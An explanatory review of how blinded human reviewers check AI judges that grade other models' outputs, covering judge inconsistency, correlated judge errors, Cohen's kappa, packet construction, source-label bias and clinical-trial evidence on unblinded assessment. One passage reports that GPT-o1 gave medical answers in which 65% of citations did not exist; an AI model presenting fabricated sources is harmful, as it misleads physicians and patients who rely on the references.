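# Blinded human review of AI-graded model outputs: design, limits and the settling of disagreements

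## How human reviewers check an AI judge

Blinded human review is a way to check the grades that AI systems give to the work of other AI systems. People label a sample of that work without knowing which system produced each item or how the AI graded it. Researchers then compare these labels with the AI's grades.

An AI judge is a language model that follows grading instructions to assess another system's output and returns a score, a category or a choice between two responses. A team measuring how often a chatbot gives unsafe advice can have a judge grade ten thousand answers overnight, more than a human team could typically grade in that time. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found that fewer than 1% of those published before 2023 used an AI judge. In 2025, 46% used an AI judge and 43% used human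 evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers compared the judge's verdicts with human ones.

### Why the verdicts need checking

Some AI judges give different verdicts when they repeat the same comparison. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models compare pairs of chatbot conversations three times, with the same prompt and settings. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

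A judge can give consistent verdicts and still judge badly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, and one of the smaller ones, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly (0.992 out of a maximum of 1). They also showed it each pair of responses in both orders. A judge with no preference for position would pick the first-listed response half the time, but Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from half. A judge can also misapply the task, and running it again repeats the fault. The title of *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that marked AI agents down for errors they were only reporting.

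Asking a second AI judge, preferably from another company, is a cheap way to check the first, but its agreement is weak evidence because the two tend to err on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of responses with a known better answer. The judges were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items and err independently, both will be wrong on 0.64% of items; 7.7 times that is about 4.9%. At that rate, the second judge would miss about six in ten of the first judge's errors.

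Adding AI judges to a panel helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. By a standard formula, a panel of k judges with average error correlation r is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, which gives 2.18 for nine judges with a correlation of 0.391. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" match the view of a human minority, but the judges still lean the same way.

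In ordinary evaluations too, AI judges can agree with each other more often than they agree with human reviewers. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research-integrity norms, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. They agreed with each other on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses. On a sample of 1,000 that three people also labelled, they matched the human majority on 90.8% and 91.5%, so the first figure alone would have made the judges look better than they were.

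### Agreement and correctness

Checking an AI judge against human reviewers raises three separate questions: whether the reviewers agree with each other, whether the judge agrees with the reviewers, and whether any of them is right. Agreement among reviewers tests the instructions as much as the people. If two careful reviewers differ on a quarter of the items, the category is probably too loosely defined, or one of them has misunderstood it. Agreement between the judge and the reviewers is evidence about whether the judge can replace those reviewers on similar items, but neither kind of agreement establishes that the labels are correct.

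In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two reviewers coded the same 100 items and agreed on 76% of them. The study's panel of AI judges agreed with one reviewer on 76% and with the other on 90%. This could mean that the panel does at least as well as a second human, or that it happens to interpret the categories the way the reviewer with 90% agreement does. The percentages give no reason to think that reviewer's interpretation is the better one.

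Reviewers and the AI judge can also agree and be wrong. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts thought more highly of a piece of research when it included meaningless equations. Reviewers and a judge who shared that weakness would agree closely on wrong labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions more generally whether human judgments always capture what an evaluation sets out to measure, and Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, warn that matching a chosen reference covers only one aspect of a judge's validity. Establishing correctness requires an outside check, such as running the code or planting a flaw in advance. Where no such check exists, human labels serve as the reference for lack of anything better.

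### The steps of a blinded review

Reviewers first decide what to sample. Many judging systems chain several small decisions into one final label, and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) argues for checking that final label, since most of the small decisions could be right while their combination is wrong. For example, if a label depends on five decisions, each right 95% of the time, and any one mistake makes the label wrong, it is right only about 77% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent.

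It is best to choose the sample before anyone has seen results. The plan in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* set the 120 outputs for human labelling, the labelling sheet and the instructions before the first call to the judge. It barred the author from labelling, barred any use of a model, and specified in advance the level of agreement at which the author could describe the judge as checked against a human. The design is good, but the human labels have not been collected yet. How the sample is drawn also affects the agreement figure, sometimes by a lot.

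Next, someone removes the identifying information from the packet, the set of items that a reviewer receives. Reviewers cannot access the key, a separate file that links each item to its source (the model, person or experimental condition that produced it) and to the judge's verdict. Source blinding hides the source, and verdict blinding hides the judge's verdict and any earlier human label. A review can use one without the other. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used both. Two authors marked 100 machine-written workflows as valid or invalid without seeing the judge's verdict or rationale, a separate rule-based score, or the model and method that generated each workflow.

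Each reviewer then labels the items alone. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), neither reviewer could see the other's labels or the judge's, and both worked from the exact prompt that the judge received. *Asking Back* (2026) did the same with three outside reviewers and also ruled out worked examples and help from AI tools. Because the reviewers and the judge have the same instructions, a disagreement between them cannot come from one having had a fuller explanation of the task.

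Agreement between reviewers needs to be measured before they discuss any items, because their labels are no longer independent afterwards. This requires items that more than one reviewer has labelled, and teams often have few of them. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, one reviewer labelled 82 items and the other 40, with an overlap of 22. They agreed on 20 of those 22 (90.9%), and one more disagreement would have lowered the figure to 86.4%.

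The researchers then reconcile differing labels into a single reference label for each item. *Tiny Moves*, for example, counted an error only when both reviewers had flagged it. No one opens the key until this is done, because a reviewer who knows the judge's verdicts may drift toward them when revising a label. Finally, the researchers compare the reference labels with the verdicts. They can also use the key to break this comparison down by condition, which is worthwhile because agreement can vary. In *SciIntBench*, agreement was lowest on prompts that disguised the improper request, both among the reviewers and between reviewers and judges.

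### A worked case: "Beyond the Assistant Turn"

*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, April 2026) shows how much such a review can achieve and what is lost when a step is skipped. The researchers gave language models a question and an assistant's answer, then had them write the user's next message. They measured how often that message was a genuine follow-up, meaning one that picks up something specific in the conversation. Many models instead repeat the original question or continue as the assistant. The judge gives a yes or no on whether each message is genuine and assigns one of eight detailed labels, such as "plausible follow-up" or "restates the previous turn".

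The choice of judge strongly affected the results. The team first used GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of three related models, and later switched to GPT-5.4 mini. With the switch, the overall rate of genuine follow-ups among messages written for real multi-turn conversations fell from 26.6% to 18.5%. For the model gpt-oss-120b, it fell from 43.0% to 16.1% on one of the two datasets. The team therefore needed to find out which judge was closer to human opinion.

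The researchers built two kinds of 100-item packet. The hard packets mixed items on which nano and the full GPT-5.4 had disagreed with items on which they had agreed. The natural-prevalence packets matched the proportions of the full data. The packets went to fellow AI researchers, who returned five completed packets. Reviewers saw the conversation and the generated message, but not which model wrote it, which dataset it came from, what the real user had said next, or any judge's label or rationale. They used the judge's criteria and gave each item a yes or no, one of the eight labels and a confidence rating.

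The results below show agreement with the reviewers on the yes-or-no question. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from chance alone.

| Judge | Hard packet | Natural-prevalence packet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini (chosen) | 87.0%, kappa 0.688 | 94.0%, kappa 0.766 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0%, kappa 0.255 | 79.0%, kappa 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4 (full) | 77.0%, kappa 0.481 | not reported |

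Mini's lead over nano is large in both packets and justifies the switch. Its lead over the full model is harder to interpret. Whenever nano and the full model gave opposite answers, one of them must differ from the human label, so a packet rich in such items lowers both models' scores without doing the same to mini's. The comparison also shows the problem with using one judge to validate another. On a different set of 965 difficult items, mini and the full GPT-5.4 agreed 90.9% of the time (kappa 0.722), which would have looked like strong evidence for mini's reliability, yet the full model matched the human labels on only 77.0% of the hard packet.

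Mini's published scores come from packets that were also used in selecting it, so they are probably slightly too high. The effect should be small with only three candidates and such wide gaps between them, but scoring mini on a fresh packet would have removed the doubt.

On the eight detailed labels, mini agreed with the reviewers only 58.5% of the time across both packets, with a kappa of 0.481. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore claim human support for the yes-or-no verdict but not for the whole set of labels. Their account of how different model families fail relies on the detailed labels, so its finer distinctions are less certain. The finding that Qwen models mostly repeat the prompt is probably safe, because an exact-match check catches verbatim copies before the judge is used.

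The team spread its reviewers over more packets instead of measuring how often they agreed with each other, so there is no way to tell how good 87.0% is. If two reviewers would agree on 87% of the hard packet, mini does about as well as another person could. If they would agree on 97%, mini gets many items wrong that people find clear. Similarly, the 58.5% could mean that mini applies the detailed labels poorly, or that the labels overlap too much for people to apply them consistently either. Some of the published examples suggest overlap. In one, gpt-oss-120b, writing as the user, writes a reminder to itself about how to format the final answer. The judge labeled this "restates the assistant turn", but "planning" was also on the list and seems at least as apt.

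### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement flatters raters when one answer is much more common than the others, because two people who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of each answer but handed the answers out at random:

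kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pradhan and Goley studied whether language models notice fabricated statistics. In one part of the study, a model reviewed a suspect claim, and an AI judge decided whether the review found the specific flaw, raised only some other concern, or raised no concern at all. No review fell into the third category. To check the judge, one of the two authors labelled 100 of these reviews without seeing its verdicts.

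| | Human: found the flaw | Human: other concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: found the flaw | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| Judge: other concern | 5 | 56 | 61 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The human and the judge agree on 39 + 56 = 95 of the 100 items, so observed agreement is 0.95. The human chose "found the flaw" 44% of the time and the judge 39%. If they answered at random at those rates, both would be expected to choose "found the flaw" on 0.44 × 0.39 = 0.1716 of the items and "other concern" on 0.56 × 0.61 = 0.3416. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.513. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513), or 0.90.

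A kappa of 0.90 is high, but the table shows that in all five disagreements the human credited the model with finding the flaw and the judge did not. Kappa would still have been 0.90 if the five had split three and two. The direction matters because the study reports a detection rate. The models found the flaw in 44% of these reviews by the human's labels and in 39% by the judge's. With a three–two split, the two rates would have differed by one percentage point. Pradhan and Goley notice the pattern and treat their published detection rates as lower bounds. That is a sensible reading, though it relies on five items and on one reviewer who was also an author, and no second reviewer tested whether another person would have been as generous.

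Kappa also depends heavily on prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to a category. Suppose two raters look for a rare fault in 100 items. Each flags five items, two of which are the same. They agree on those two and on the 92 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 94%. But chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is only 0.035 / 0.095, or 0.37. GPT-5.4 mini also reached 94% agreement on the natural-prevalence packet, but with a kappa of 0.766. This implies that chance agreement there was about 0.74, so the same 94% was much further above chance.

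Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes it to very common outcomes, or to a rater who strongly favours one answer. The effect can be stronger than in the example above. If the two raters' five flags had not overlapped at all, they would still have agreed on 90% of the items, but kappa would have been just below zero. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case of this kind. Another of Pradhan and Goley's tables contains a real instance of the paradox. The judge and the human agreed 98% of the time on whether a model had remarked on a conflict of interest, yet kappa was 0.49. The human had found three such remarks and the judge had found one.

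When the rare category is the one that matters, the low kappa is more informative than the 94% agreement, although some people see the paradox as a defect in kappa. The two imaginary raters flagged eight different items between them but agreed on only two of these, so anyone relying on either rater to find the fault should worry, despite the 94% agreement. The safest practice is to print the four counts so that readers can calculate the other figures themselves.

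Papers often translate kappa into verbal labels, which deserve little weight. A medical study, *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, compares two popular scales. Mini's kappa of 0.688 on the hard packet is "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale but "moderate" on McHugh's. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch called their own cut-offs arbitrary.

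A packet of 100 items also leaves a wide margin of error. *Asking Back* reports a kappa of 0.84 on one set of 100, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.94. Shekkizhar and colleagues give no intervals. If their kappa of 0.688 is based on 100 comparisons, the usual approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.85, from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

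## Hiding which system wrote the response

Under source blinding, reviewers are not told whether a response came from the newest model or from a model their own team built, which keeps that information from affecting their labels. Reviewers may still guess the source from the writing, and they still have their own preferences about length and tone, so blinding addresses only one cause of bias.

Besides the model's name, other details can reveal which system wrote a response. In a comparison of one model before and after safety training, a column that reads "after" is as informative as a name. File names, timestamps and recorded response times may also differ between systems. Evaluation logs often list all of one model's responses before the next model's, so a reviewer who recognises one response can work out which model wrote those around it. One model may use more headings and bullet points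 while another writes plain paragraphs. Some models also open with a stock phrase. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, which set GPT-4's texts beside a human author's, Haverals and Martin (2026) deleted openers such as "Here is the rewritten version:" and left the texts otherwise unchanged.

### Building the packet

Whoever prepares the packet starts by copying the fields that reviewers need, usually the prompt and the response, into a new file. This is safer than deleting unwanted fields from the original, because it is easy to overlook a column. A script then assigns each item a random code, such as "K7Q2". Codes like "A-014" and "B-014" hide the systems' names but still show which items came from the same system, so a reviewer who recognizes the system behind one item can identify it in every item with the same letter.

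Next, the script shuffles the rows, which breaks up the blocks and protects against drift. Reviewers may become stricter or more lenient as they work, and if all of one model's responses come first, that change will look like a difference between the models. In *ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis*, Keles, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave three surgeons their material in two batches, at least seven days apart, with responses from both models in each. Any change in the surgeons' standards between batches would therefore have affected both models.

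When reviewers compare two responses side by side, the script also decides at random which one goes on the left. People can favour one side, as did the AI judge with the strong position preference in Norman, Rivera and Hughes's tests. If reviewers pick the left-hand response 55% of the time when the two are equally good, a model that always appears on the left will win 55% of those pairs. If the sides are random, its expected share is 50%.

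All the items should also look alike. Keles and colleagues used one font and size and left model names and versions out of the booklets, but they did not edit the text. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, went further in a study of medical answers and gave every blinded response a similar layout, length and language style. That hides more, but it also changes what the reviewers are judging. If one model rambles, cutting its answers to a standard length hides a fault that its users would see. Using a common font doesn't have this drawback, but rewriting the responses makes sense only if the study is about content alone.

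For pairs, the key must also record which response was on which side. Ideally, only a script reads the key. If someone on a small team has to see it before the reviewers finish, that person should not label items or answer reviewers' questions about particular items. Searching the packet for model and company names before it goes out is also worthwhile, because responses sometimes include the name of the model that wrote them.

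### Why an instruction is not enough

If the source is left out of the review packet, anyone can open the packet and confirm that it is hidden. Leaving the source visible and asking reviewers to ignore it relies on their self-control, and no one, including the reviewers, can tell afterwards whether it worked.

Medical researchers have managed to blind raters even when the material makes it difficult. For *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) needed raters to assess the design of published trials without knowing certain results. They blanked out the relevant tables, graphs and text in the PDFs, and no rater accidentally saw the results. In the stroke trial *PRECIOUS*, patients and doctors know who received which treatment, but the three adjudicators who score video recordings of patient interviews held 90 days later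 do not.

Published reports do not always explain how the blinding worked. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* examined 52 trials, 18 of which relied on ratings by an assessor or clinician. All 18 reported that the assessors were blinded, but five did not describe how they kept them blinded. An AI evaluation that states only that "reviewers were blind to model identity" leaves out the same information, which the team could provide by publishing the review packet and the script that made it.

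According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analytical technique can reliably correct for the bias that results when blinding fails. But if a team running an AI evaluation discovers a leak, it can send the same responses to new reviewers, because saved responses, unlike a patient's condition, do not change.

### What happens when people see the source

Haverals and Martin tested whether source labels change people's judgments. They showed 556 people pairs of short passages and asked which better matched a named style, such as "Cockney" or "Science Fiction". One passage came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in 99 ways. GPT-4 wrote the other. Each person made five choices, 2,780 in all.

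The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In the blind condition, the passages were labeled "A" and "B", and nothing in the task mentioned AI. In the second, each passage carried the name of its true author, Queneau or GPT-4. In the third, the researchers swapped the two names. Thirteen AI judges did the same task.

| Labels | People who chose the AI text | AI judges that chose the AI text |
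|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The reversed condition is needed because labels, besides naming an author, reveal that the study is about AI and may change how carefully people read. People without labels took about 116 seconds to decide, compared with about 90 seconds for people with them. Either effect could have contributed to the fall from 55.3% to 47.8%. People who saw true labels and people who saw reversed labels read the same texts with the same two labels, and only the pairing differed. The 13.7-point gap between these groups therefore isolates the effect of moving the human label from one text to the other.

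The two labelled conditions average 54.7%, almost the same as the blind figure. So the labels seem to have shifted choices towards whichever text was presented as human, with little other effect.

The 7.5-point difference between no labels and true labels is more relevant to someone planning a review, because a team that doesn't blind its reviewers will normally show them the true source. That difference was enough to change the conclusion here, as blind readers had a small but statistically significant preference for GPT-4's texts, while readers who saw the true labels had no significant preference.

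Part of the effect may be respect for a famous author, since the labels "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" differ in prestige as well as in kind. Haverals and Martin found a similar pattern with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tried these only on AI judges. The margins of error, about three points either side, may also be slightly too narrow. They are the size expected if every choice were independent, but each person made five choices.

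The AI judges shifted by 34.3 points between true and reversed labels, and all 13 were more susceptible to the labels than the human average. In a second experiment, with texts by 14 different models, the shift was 25.8 points. Switching the labels changed the judge's choice in about a third of cases. It therefore makes sense to remove source names from the judge's prompt as well as from the reviewers' packet. If only the judge sees the names, some of its disagreements with the reviewers may be reactions to the names.

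People may be harder to sway when they can check the answer. One of the styles was a lipogram, here a text that avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's version contained nine. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, compared with 6 of 33 when it carried Queneau's name. AI judges chose it more often under his name, 23 of 36 compared with 11 of 38 with true labels. The human groups are too small to show that the reversed label made people less likely to choose the text, but there is no sign that it made them excuse the mistakes.

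### Two studies that found no difference

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of source labels on ratings of short fiction. Each participant read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The story was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or to Claude, or had no author line. The 254 people in the analysis rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it, and whether they would recommend it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

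The lack of an effect is not simply due to participants overlooking the label. They typically estimated that the author had spent 148 minutes on the story when it was labelled as human-written and 6 minutes when it was labelled as AI-written. The analysis also excluded 43 of the 300 people recruited because they could not correctly say who the author was supposed to be.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, as Todasco and Cesare acknowledge. Their published averages and standard deviations give the human label's advantage a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.6 points. An advantage of half a point would matter in many comparisons between models.

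The difference in task may also help explain why Haverals and Martin found an effect and this study did not. When two texts are about equally good, a slight bias can decide which one a person picks, but it may be too weak to raise a rating from 4 to 5. If so, source labels do more harm in side-by-side comparisons than in single ratings, though neither study tested this.

The label's effect also depended on participants' opinion of AI. Those with a low opinion were less willing to recommend the story under the AI label than under the human one, but the gap disappeared among those with a high opinion. A sample of 254 people will include a range of attitudes, but a typical review has two or three reviewers, so one person's dislike of AI, or of one company, can affect a large share of the reviewers' labels.

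The study by Ben Shitrit and colleagues appears to test blinding more directly, because it compares blinded and unblinded ratings by the same people. Five physicians rated 75 AI answers to clinical questions knowing which model had written each one, and later rated another 75 without knowing. The median rating was 4.0 out of 5 both times (p = 0.90).

However, the two stages differed in more than blinding. In the first, the physicians questioned the models themselves, with up to ten questions per case, and stopped when they chose to. In the second, researchers prompted the models on a new set of cases and then standardised the answers. Of the citations checked for relevance, 99% were relevant to the case in the first stage, compared with 86% in the second. These differences could have hidden an effect of blinding, so the equal medians do not show that it had none. For example, physicians in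 the first stage might have marked answers down because they knew that an AI wrote them, but marked them up because their own follow-up questions had produced more useful answers.

The ratings may also have been too coarse to reveal a difference. The researchers calculated that the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a point or more, assuming a standard deviation of one point. Satisfaction was not noticeably lower for one of the models, GPT-o1, even though 65% of its citations did not exist. Ratings that did not reflect this flaw could easily fail to reflect the influence of a label too. A cleaner test would give physicians the same answers to the same questions and randomly choose which of them see the model's name.

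### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for much longer. In some clinical trials, the outcome assessor who decides whether a wound has healed knows whether the patient received the new treatment, much as a reviewer may know which model wrote a response.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients. For each type of assessor, they calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the new treatment. They divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one, so a result below 1 means the treatment looked better to the unblinded assessors. The average was 0.64, which means unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%.

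A few mistakes that all favor the treatment can produce a bias of this size. Suppose blinded assessors find that wounds fail to heal in 30 of 100 treated patients and 40 of 100 untreated ones. The odds ratio is (30/70) / (40/60), or 0.64. An unblinded assessor agrees about everyone except six treated patients, whose wounds she counts as healed. The odds ratio falls to (24/76) / (40/60), or 0.47, exaggerating the treatment's effect by 26% even though the assessors agree on 97% of the patients.

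In the trials with available data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Reclassifying a median of only 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Most disagreements favoured neither treatment, so they largely cancelled out. A team that checks an AI judge should therefore examine disagreements separately for each source, because the judge can favour one model even when overall agreement is high.

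The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among control patients and 35% fewer among patients who received the experimental treatment. The bias also varied greatly between trials, and in some it went in the opposite direction. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using their average to correct the results of other trials.

A later and much larger study, MetaBLIND, found no average effect of blinding. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), including Hróbjartsson, reported it in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, which drew on 1,153 trials. They compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not, rather than comparing two assessors within a trial. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, later pooled studies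 of both kinds. The table gives the results for assessors who judged yes-or-no outcomes, though the MetaBLIND results also include measurements on a scale.

| Study | Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Within 21 trials | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between 1,579 trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
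| Moustgaard and colleagues | Between 397 trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

Comparisons between trials are less direct, because trials with blinded assessors differ in other ways from trials without them. Moustgaard and colleagues give an example of how this could hide a bias. Trials that admit a broad range of patients and control treatment less strictly may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would offset any exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Misclassifying some trials as blinded or unblinded would also tend to push the result towards 1.

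This cannot be the whole explanation, since the other between-trial studies, taken together, did find an effect. Moustgaard and colleagues also adjusted for other features of the trials, which made little difference. They still recommend blinding, and their interval is wide enough that an exaggeration of about 10% would be compatible with both their result and the pooled ones.

The evidence is more consistent for outcomes that require judgment. In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) reviewed 41 studies and concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate effects on subjective outcomes (ratio 0.69). They considered the effect of unblinded assessment on other outcomes uncertain. An earlier review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*,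 reports a negligible effect when studies analysed objective and subjective outcomes together (ratio 1.01).

Some subjective outcomes are exceptions. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 overall and 1.01 for subjective harms. This may be because assessors who hope a treatment will work have less influence over whether a patient reports a side effect. But the comparison was again between trials, so it has the same weakness as MetaBLIND.

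The within-trial comparisons are the better guide for AI evaluation because they hold the patients constant, as a review can hold the responses constant. But they do not show how large the bias will be in a particular review. Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and reviewers of AI outputs may have weaker hopes for one source than doctors have for a new treatment, or stronger hopes if they built the model.

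### When source blinding matters most

Source blinding probably matters most when the label calls for judgment. The reviewer may affect whether an answer is labeled "helpful" or "evasive", but not whether a program passes its tests. In the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. That difference could be due to chance, though, and Moustgaard and colleagues found no such pattern, so the case for expecting one rests partly on common sense.

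Researchers who label their own model's outputs have a stake in the result and so a reason to be lenient. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no significant link between an assessor's involvement in a trial and the size of the bias, but with only 21 trials they could easily have missed one. Hiding the source takes little effort, so it would be unwise to rely on that result and let a model's developers label its outputs when they can see which system wrote them.

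Blinding matters more when two models have similar failure rates. In a sample of 100 responses per model, three biased labels can reverse the ranking if the failure rates are 12% and 10%, but not if they are 40% and 10%.

The effect of disclosing AI use also depends on the type of writing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people read texts and rate the supposed author. They then told the readers what share of the text AI had written or edited, and asked them to rate the author again. Ratings fell further as the stated share rose. Trust, caring and likability fell most sharply for personal writing, such as a letter of thanks or a message to a friend in hospital. One participant said that even a little AI use in an apology letter would make them doubt its sincerity.

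Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant, which may be somewhat reassuring when the reviewers are AI researchers. But participants were rating the author rather than the text, and it is reasonable to think less of someone who delegates an apology. They also learned about the AI just after giving a first rating, which may have suggested that they should change it. The study is better evidence about when people care who wrote something than about how much a label would distort a review.

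All three experiments with source labels concern human versus AI authorship. Most AI evaluations compare one model with another, and a reviewer's preference between two companies could be stronger or weaker than their preference between people and machines. To find out, a team can adapt Haverals and Martin's method by showing some reviewers the true model names and others the same names swapped, then comparing the labels the two groups give the same responses.

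## When reviewers can still tell who wrote it

Blinding can fail even when a team removes every identifying detail from a packet, because reviewers may still know which system wrote the outputs.

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, took 70 questions about drug treatment that a German hospital's drug information centre had received, mostly from physicians. They paired the centre's answers with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, deleted sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence", put each pair in random order and labelled the answers A and B. Three physicians, also co-authors, compared the answers and still correctly identified ChatGPT's in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 pairs.

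The three evaluators preferred the centre's answer in 207 of 210 comparisons. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge a "de facto unblinding" that may have influenced these judgments, though they call the evaluators blinded in their abstract. The word accurately describes the procedure, but readers will think the evaluators did not know whose answer they were judging.

### What gives a source away

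ChatGPT's answers in that study had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'. The evaluators may also have known from earlier research that chatbots tend to write more. Krichevsky and colleagues did not examine which features the evaluators relied on, so length is only the most obvious candidate.

Length can also distinguish one model from another. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Ozcan and Allaf (2026) had three orthodontists score answers from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 60 invented patient messages, each in English and Turkish. No English answer from Claude or GPT-4o was longer than 357 words, while about three-quarters of Gemini's English answers had at least 471. A reviewer who knew this pattern could have identified about 45 of Gemini's 60 English answers by length alone.

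A reviewer who doesn't know any model's name may still notice a group of very long answers in the packet, form an opinion of whoever wrote them, and carry it from one answer to the next. Random item codes don't prevent this, because the reviewer can link the answers by how they are written.

### What editing removes

Giving every item the same layout loses little when the items already have a fixed form. In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, Alnomasy, Alrashedi and colleagues (2026) put 25 exam questions from ChatGPT and 25 from nursing educators into one template, with the same font, numbering and answer structure. The 27 educators who rated them later identified the source correctly 51.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. A multiple-choice question leaves its writer much less room for a personal style than an answer to a worried patient does.

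Shortening the text can hide errors as well as a tendency to ramble. An editor who cuts one of ChatGPT's 186-word answers to 77 words has to decide what to keep. One answer in the pharmacotherapy study described tazobactam, a drug used alongside antibiotics, as a sedative. An editor who cut that sentence would have removed the kind of error the evaluators were there to find.

Heavy editing also changes whose work reviewers are judging. ChatGPT's exam questions went through repeated prompting and expert refinement, while educators checked each of their own questions only once. Alnomasy and colleagues acknowledge that the extra refinement may explain why ChatGPT's questions were rated slightly higher. It may also have removed signs of ChatGPT's style. The ratings and the near-chance guesses therefore apply to ChatGPT's questions after experts had improved them.

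A team can instead use the prompt to remove a clue. Ozcan and Allaf told all three models to leave out disclaimers, partly because some models write much longer ones than others. This avoids editing by hand and treats the models equally, but reviewers see only how the models behave under that instruction. Ozcan and Allaf accept that the scores may be higher than they would have been with disclaimers.

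Another option is to leave the text unchanged and adjust the scores for length. In the orthodontic study, length and total score had a correlation of 0.75. Gemini's English answers scored 0.19 points higher than Claude's on a five-point scale before adjustment and 0.07 points lower after it. The adjustment doesn't explain why Gemini's lead was associated with length. Raters may have rewarded padding, or the longer answers may have been more thorough and deserved their scores. Raters may also have scored Gemini higher because they recognized it, and adjusting for length would remove some of that effect too.

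### Asking reviewers to guess

The usual way to test whether blinding worked is to ask reviewers who they think wrote each response. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance on Medical School Essay-Style Concept Appraisal*, Mehta, Haddad and colleagues (2025) gave ten expert graders one essay question each. Each grader marked four or five answers by medical students and two by Bing Chat, a chatbot based on GPT-4, without knowing that AI had written any of them. Afterwards they guessed the source of each answer and were right about 36 of 68 (53%).

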